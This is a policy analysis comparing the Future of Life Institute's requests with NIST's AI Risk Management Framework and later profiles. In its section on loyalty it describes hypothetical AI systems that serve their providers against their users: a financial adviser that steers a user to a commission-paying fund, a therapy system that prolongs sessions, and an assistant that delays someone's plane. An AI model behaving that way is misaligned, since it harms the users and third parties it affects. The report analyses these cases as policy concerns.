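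NIST kept both outcomes in version 1.0. Under Map 2.2, it wants organisations to document a system's knowledge limits in enough detail to inform decisions. Under Measure 2.6, they show that the system can fail safely, particularly beyond those limits. An organisation can satisfy Map 2.2 with a written description, but FLI had asked for guidance on building systems that recognise their own limits. Measure 2.6 is closer to that request, because a system usually has to detect a problem before it can respond safely, but NIST does not explain how to achieve this or how the task differs for general-purpose models.

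### Foundation models and heavier testing

In its January 2022 comments, the Future of Life Institute urged NIST to cover foundation models throughout the framework, though it acknowledged that most people would apply the framework to fairly narrow AI. It also proposed adding "or runs autonomously" where NIST referred to the way people use a system, since a system acting alone can cause harm that does not result from how anyone uses it.

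In its more specific comments on the initial draft, FLI named several large language models, including OpenAI's GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and Google's PaLM, and said that companies were already deploying such models commercially. It expected these models to need more sophisticated evaluation, testing and quality assurance, because their decisions and output would differ in kind from those of narrow systems. It also argued that systems with a wider range of foreseeable uses and misuses should carry a heavier burden of risk management.

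NIST does not use the term "foundation model" in version 1.0, but it discusses "pre-trained models" in several places. In Appendix B, on how AI differs from traditional software, NIST notes that it is hard to predict how the emergent properties of large pre-trained models will fail. These properties appear in the whole system without anyone having designed them. The second draft already included that point, and in version 1.0 NIST added that existing guidance could not "confront the challenging risks related to generative AI", meaning AI that produces text, images or other content.

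NIST made two more additions in the same revision. Under Manage 3.2, organisations monitor the pre-trained models they use for development. Section 6 allows for "cross-sectoral" profiles on matters such as the use of large language models. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, between the second draft and version 1.0, and the public attention it attracted may explain these additions just as well as FLI's comments do.

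Manage 3.2 is the only numbered outcome specifically about pre-trained models, and it is directed at organisations that build on them. The hospital would monitor the language model as part of its own system. It could track errors in the summaries but could not inspect the training data or correct the model for everyone else. FLI's request would have placed more of the work on the developer.

Section 1.2.3 is where NIST came closest to FLI's position on testing. NIST writes there that the extent to which a deployer can tailor a system to its own context "can be a contributing factor" in setting priorities. General-purpose models are very easy to tailor, so this could justify giving them more attention. But NIST does not say whether being easy to tailor should raise or lower a system's priority, and it sets no additional tests.

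FLI's objection also applies to being valid and reliable, which NIST treats as a necessary condition for the other characteristics on its list. NIST defines validation as confirming that a system meets the requirements for "a specific intended use or application". The hospital can validate its summarising tool in this sense, but the developer can validate the model only for chosen uses, not for all the uses its customers may find.

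In 2021, FLI also asked NIST to prescribe red-teaming for unexpected uses of sufficiently risky systems. Version 1.0 does not mention red-teaming. The closest outcome, Measure 1.3, involves independent assessors or internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers. These reviewers could search for unexpected uses, but they could also comply by reviewing the tests the developers had already chosen.

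### The case for judging risk in context

NIST argued for organising the framework around context much as it argued against a single risk tolerance. In the second draft, it wrote that AI systems "are not inherently bad or risky", and that their surroundings often determine whether they cause harm. On that view, testing every system for the dangers of every setting would waste money.

Deployers also have information that developers lack. In version 1.0, NIST says that risk is hard to manage without knowing the context, and that the importance of each trustworthiness characteristic varies with the situation. The hospital knows who reads its summaries and whether a doctor checks them. It must also follow medical rules that a general test could not easily reproduce.

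This argument is convincing for harms that come from a poor match between a system and its setting, but weaker for flaws that a model has in every setting, such as the missing "not". Chris McClean of Avanade made a similar objection in his notes on the second draft, suggesting that a system trained on harmful data would be bad in any context. NIST dropped the disputed sentence from version 1.0 but kept the general approach.

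Deliberate misuse is harder still to manage through context, because a fraudster who uses the language model to write scam messages will not document that purpose under Map 1.1. The developer, or a company that controls access to the model, is much better placed to look for this danger in advance. It would be sensible for developers to test what a model can do and which faults their customers will inherit, and for deployers to test how it performs in their own setting. NIST describes responsibility as shared, which allows this division of testing but does not establish it.

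### Profiles and later guidance

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, supplied much of the missing guidance for developers in a profile for general-purpose AI and foundation models, published in November 2023 and updated in January 2025. The profile follows the numbering of NIST's outcomes, so an organisation can use it alongside the framework. Developers are advised to identify potential misuses as well as uses under Map 1.1, and to use red teams to look for dangerous capabilities and other emergent properties under Measure 1.1.

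The Berkeley profile also divides work between developers and deployers, assigning each task to the organisation with substantially better information or ability to carry it out than others in the supply chain. In the example, the developer would investigate the model's tendency to drop "not", and the hospital would check the effect on patients. This is close to what FLI wanted, but the profile is voluntary and does not come from NIST.

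NIST began its own profile after President Biden's executive order of October 2023 instructed it to write a generative AI companion to the framework. FLI sent its views in February 2024, and NIST published the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1) that July. The profile covers twelve risks, including confidently stated falsehoods, help with chemical or biological weapons, and problems that arise when companies combine components from different suppliers. It suggests more than 200 actions across the framework's four functions, from which organisations can choose according to their own goals and priorities.

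With this profile, NIST largely met FLI's request to cover foundation models throughout the process. The profile also discusses red-teaming and warns that existing pre-deployment tests may be inadequate or poorly matched to actual use. But generative AI and general-purpose AI are different categories. A program that only composes piano music is generative but narrow, and the profile has no measure of generality to distinguish it from a model that can also write software and give legal advice.

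NIST's draft guidance on misuse of foundation models, NIST AI 800-1, moved further away from assessing risk by intended use. The second draft, from January 2025, is mainly for developers, who should anticipate how someone could misuse a model, measure its relevant capabilities and manage the risk before release. A developer can begin this work without knowing who its customers will be, which is what FLI had asked for in 2021. However, the draft covers only deliberate misuse, not accidents such as a faulty summary at a hospital.

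NIST has since turned to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. In August 2025 it proposed sets of security controls for several kinds of AI system, including single agents and groups of agents, and in January 2026 it asked the public how to secure agents. This work addresses part of the concern behind FLI's phrase "or runs autonomously", but it concentrates on security. The White House has requested changes to the framework, but those listed in the notice above NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) do not concern agents or general-purpose models.

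## Loyalty to users, benefits against harms, and incentives

An AI system can harm its users while working as its provider intended, if the provider profits from the harm. FLI raised this problem in all three of its submissions and proposed "loyalty" as the remedy.

### What FLI meant by loyalty

In its RFI response, the Future of Life Institute called an AI agent loyal to someone to the extent that it "successfully serves or adopts" that person's goals and interests. The Institute based this idea on human fiduciaries, such as doctors, lawyers and therapists, who must put a client's interests first. In *AI loyalty* (2020), Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues wrote that an AI system could be even more loyal than a human professional, because it presumably has no salary or pride to protect. However, its developers choose its objectives, and they have interests of their own.

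In January 2022, the Future of Life Institute defined disloyalty as a mismatch between the interests a system appears to serve and those it actually serves. By this definition, a shopping assistant is disloyal if it promises the best deal but favours its owner's products, whereas a shop's chatbot can openly promote the shop's goods without being disloyal.

FLI wrote that loyalty to users could come in degrees, and that a system could serve several parties or respect limits such as human rights law, provided users knew how loyal it was to them. *AI Loyalty by Design* (Aguirre, Reiner and colleagues, 2021), the other paper FLI cited, suggested that governance frameworks could require loyalty in appropriate contexts and encourage it elsewhere.

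Some limits are necessary because serving one person can mean harming another. The AI researcher Stuart Russell imagined an assistant whose user has accidentally booked an anniversary dinner with his wife and a dinner with a visiting secretary-general for the same evening. The assistant solves the problem by delaying the secretary-general's plane. Aguirre and colleagues replied that an advanced loyal assistant would consider other people because its user does, and would act within hard ethical limits. They conceded that this would not stop bad actors from using loyal assistants for bad ends.

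### An adviser that earns a commission

Suppose a company offers a free AI financial adviser, and a user asks it where to invest $100,000 for 30 years. Two funds earn 5% a year before fees. One charges 0.1% a year, while the other charges 1% and pays the company a commission. The cheaper fund would grow to about $420,000 and the expensive one to about $324,000, so recommending the expensive fund would cost the user about $96,000. The user might never notice, because the investment grows either way.

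An AI therapist could have a similar conflict. If the provider earns money from every session, it has a reason to keep patients coming back after they have recovered. In its comments on the initial draft, the Future of Life Institute warned that nothing would stop AI therapy, medical or legal systems from completely breaching the duties that human professionals hold.

FLI said that transparency came closest to addressing the problem but was "still insufficient". It distinguished a hidden conflict of interest from the provider's opportunity to manipulate the user. Telling the user about the commission would reveal the conflict, but a persuasive adviser could still talk the user into the expensive fund.

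Aguirre and colleagues also doubted that people would read such disclosures. Companies have an incentive to bury them in long terms of use. If regulators prevent this, the notices can become so common that people dismiss them without reading, as they do with privacy notices in Europe. Aguirre and colleagues therefore wanted designers to eliminate clear conflicts where possible and prominently disclose any that remained.

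Changing how the provider earns money can eliminate a conflict of interest. Aguirre and colleagues suggested selling assistants by subscription or including them in the price of a phone, so that revenue would not depend on what the assistant recommends. They acknowledged that poorer people might then have less access to loyal assistants. A subscription would work well for the financial adviser but less well for the therapist, whose provider would still profit from keeping patients subscribed.

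### What NIST covered instead

Version 1.0 does not list loyalty as a characteristic of trustworthy AI. In section 3.4, on accountability and transparency, NIST defines transparency as the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people interacting with it. This covers design decisions, training data, the model's structure, its intended uses, and who made deployment decisions. NIST also discusses how to notify users of adverse outcomes and the need to protect proprietary information. It does not mention who profits from a system's advice. The phrase "conflicts of interest" appears only in the introduction to Measure, where NIST says independent review can mitigate such conflicts in testing.

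The financial adviser could do well on most of NIST's list. It could be reliable, secure and careful with personal data, and it could steer all groups of customers equally towards the expensive fund. It could also explain, truthfully, that the fund suits long-term investors. NIST's definition of safety covers danger to property, but few companies would count an ordinary fee as such a danger.

Map 1.1 is closer to FLI's idea because it has organisations document their users "along with their expectations". A company that did this carefully would find that its users expect impartial advice, but NIST does not ask the company to meet that expectation or to tell users if it won't.

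Loyalty was hard to include. Aguirre and colleagues admitted that lawmakers would struggle to define a user's "best interest", especially when the user's interests conflict. Loyalty also fits awkwardly into a framework about harm. Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that developers owe fiduciary duties to people who come to rely on their assistants, and that a developer can breach these duties without harming anyone. If the adviser chose the expensive fund for its commission and the fund happened to do better, the company would still have been disloyal, but an assessment of the probability and size of harm might show nothing wrong.

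Disclosure would have been easier to include in the framework. Under Map 1.4, organisations already define a system's business value, and NIST could have asked them to document and disclose any conflict between that value and users' interests. This would have made such conflicts harder to overlook, though it would not have satisfied FLI.

The gap matters more now that companies are releasing AI agents that spend users' money. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) found no requirements or standard mechanisms for disclosing agent developers' and deployers' conflicts of interest. Its main example is Amazon's shopping agent, whose users are not told how it weighs Amazon's products against alternatives. This is evidence that Amazon has an incentive to steer customers, but not that it does so.

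Genasci Smith and colleagues want Congress to impose a duty of loyalty on developers and deployers, starting in sectors such as healthcare and finance. They would not place the duty on the software, which is not a legal person and has no assets to pay damages. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would bar agents from some self-serving behaviour at users' expense. The Future of Life Institute has continued to use the idea outside its work with NIST, listing loyalty among its four core principles for AI governance in a submission to the United Nations.

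### Benefits counted as risk

FLI also worried about how companies would weigh harms to users against benefits. NIST's concept paper proposed a broad definition of risk that included positive effects. FLI agreed that companies should consider both harms and benefits, and noted that many fields call potential good outcomes "upside risk". But it objected to calling both "risk", because commercial pressure could then lead companies to under-report harms. In April 2022 it added that companies should not offset harms against benefits.

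Suppose a therapy app helps 990 users by one unit each and harms ten others by 50 units each. The net benefit is 990 − 500, or 490 units. An app that helps 490 users by one unit each and harms nobody has the same net benefit. A company that looked only at the total would consider the apps equally good, although one of them seriously harms ten users. If the company also counted its own revenue as a benefit, it could offset harm to users with money that went to its shareholders.

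FLI asked NIST to have organisations document how they weigh a system's benefits against its harms. It thought a written record would show how much a company valued the benefits compared with the remaining risk.

In version 1.0, NIST kept the broad definition of risk, in which an event's consequences can be positive, negative or both. But NIST separates benefits from harms in three of the Core's outcomes.

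| Outcome | What the organisation documents |
|---|---|
| Map 3.1 | Potential benefits of the system working as intended |
| Map 3.2 | Potential costs, including non-monetary ones, from errors or from the way the system works |
| Manage 1.4 | "Negative residual risks" to end users and to organisations that acquire the system |

Manage 1.4 refers to "negative" risks, so benefits are not counted in the total. The therapy company would have to record the remaining risk to its patients no matter how many others the app had helped. This largely addresses FLI's concern about under-reported harms.

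NIST did not adopt FLI's request to document how benefits are weighed against harms. It says a decision to deploy should consider relative risks, costs and benefits, and under Manage 1.1 an organisation determines whether to proceed. Neither passage calls for a written explanation of why the benefits were worth the harms, and NIST did not include FLI's warning against netting the two. A company could complete all three records in the table and still base its decision on the net figure.

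### Requests about organisations

FLI's requests about how companies organise their work were less controversial, and most have at least a partial match in version 1.0.

| FLI's request | Nearest match in version 1.0 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A confidential, anonymised incident database | Govern 4.3, on identifying incidents and sharing information; Manage 4.3, on telling relevant people about incidents and errors | A shared database, and confidentiality for companies that report |
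| Defined roles for managing AI risk | Govern 2.1, on documenting roles, responsibilities and lines of communication | A list of the roles an organisation needs |
| An ombudsman or whistleblower protection | None | The whole request |
| A stated frequency for evaluating risks | Govern 1.5, on deciding how often to review the risk management process | An explicit schedule for each risk assessment |
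| Product managers included among designers | Appendix A, which names them among the people who carry out AI design | Nothing of substance |

These matches do not show that FLI caused the changes, since clear roles and regular reviews are ordinary parts of risk management.

The lack of a whistleblower provision is the most important gap. Measure 3.3 gives users and affected communities a way to report problems and appeal outcomes. Employees have documented lines of communication under Govern 2.1, but these may lead to the managers who ignored their warnings. An engineer who objected to the financial adviser's commission could have fewer protected options than a customer who complained about it.

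### Why a company would follow a voluntary framework

FLI considered incentives from the start, and its RFI response gave three reasons why organisations adopt voluntary rules for AI. Governments can use such rules to warn that binding ones may follow. Companies may adopt them together to persuade governments that binding rules are unnecessary. Companies also adopt rules that bring them tangible benefits. FLI asked NIST to study these incentives when designing the framework.

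NIST acknowledged the difficulty but left others to address it. In section 1.2.4 of version 1.0, it says that organisations need suitable incentive structures and that using the framework alone will not provide them.

FLI returned to the subject when NIST released version 1.0. In its January 2023 statement, the Future of Life Institute called the framework "a global public good" and a crucial step towards a culture of identifying and mitigating risk. It welcomed NIST's commitment to keep updating the text and did not repeat its complaint about loyalty. It also said that in reality companies would need incentives, and proposed four:

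- prestigious AI conferences could require compliance with the framework from people submitting work;
- insurers could offer better coverage to organisations that use it or a similar tool to evaluate risks;
- governments could favour suppliers that demonstrably comply;
- consumers could come to think well of companies that publicly commit resources to it.

Insurers and government buyers seem the most promising, because they can give companies a financial reason to manage risk well and can ask for evidence. Conferences mainly reach researchers, and consumers can rarely check a company's internal processes. All four proposals need some way to judge compliance, which NIST did not supply. NIST says that the actions in the Core are not a checklist and that organisations may select only some of the categories, so an insurer or government buyer would have to decide which categories mattered.

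### Legal defences in Texas and Colorado

Some state lawmakers have tried a different incentive, protection in court. House Bill 149 (Texas Legislature, 2025) created AI rules that took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), it offers companies a defence against civil penalties or an injunction sought by the state's attorney general if they substantially comply with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile "or another nationally or internationally recognized risk management framework". Version 1.0 of NIST's main framework would probably qualify under the broader wording.

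Law firms describe the scope of this defence differently. DLA Piper presents substantial compliance as a defence in its own right. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* describes a narrower defence that also requires the company to have discovered the violation itself through a risk review. The narrower reading fits the clause better, because the words DLA Piper quotes end with "an internal review process", which makes sense as a way of discovering a violation. On that reading, a company cannot simply adopt NIST's guidance and ignore problems until the attorney general finds them.

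Colorado planned a defence of its own, but it never came into force. The state passed a broad AI law in 2024 that was due to take effect in February 2026, then delayed it until 30 June. In May 2026 the Colorado General Assembly replaced it with *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions*. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and keeps requirements for transparency, disclosure and record-keeping.

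The replacement leaves out the earlier law's affirmative defences and its duty to maintain a risk management programme, as Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* explains. GLACIS, a compliance vendor, notes that following NIST's framework is therefore no longer a codified legal defence in Colorado. Losing the defence matters less because lawmakers also removed the duty of reasonable care that companies might have been accused of breaching. But a company that adopted the framework to prepare for the 2024 law now has less reason to keep using it.
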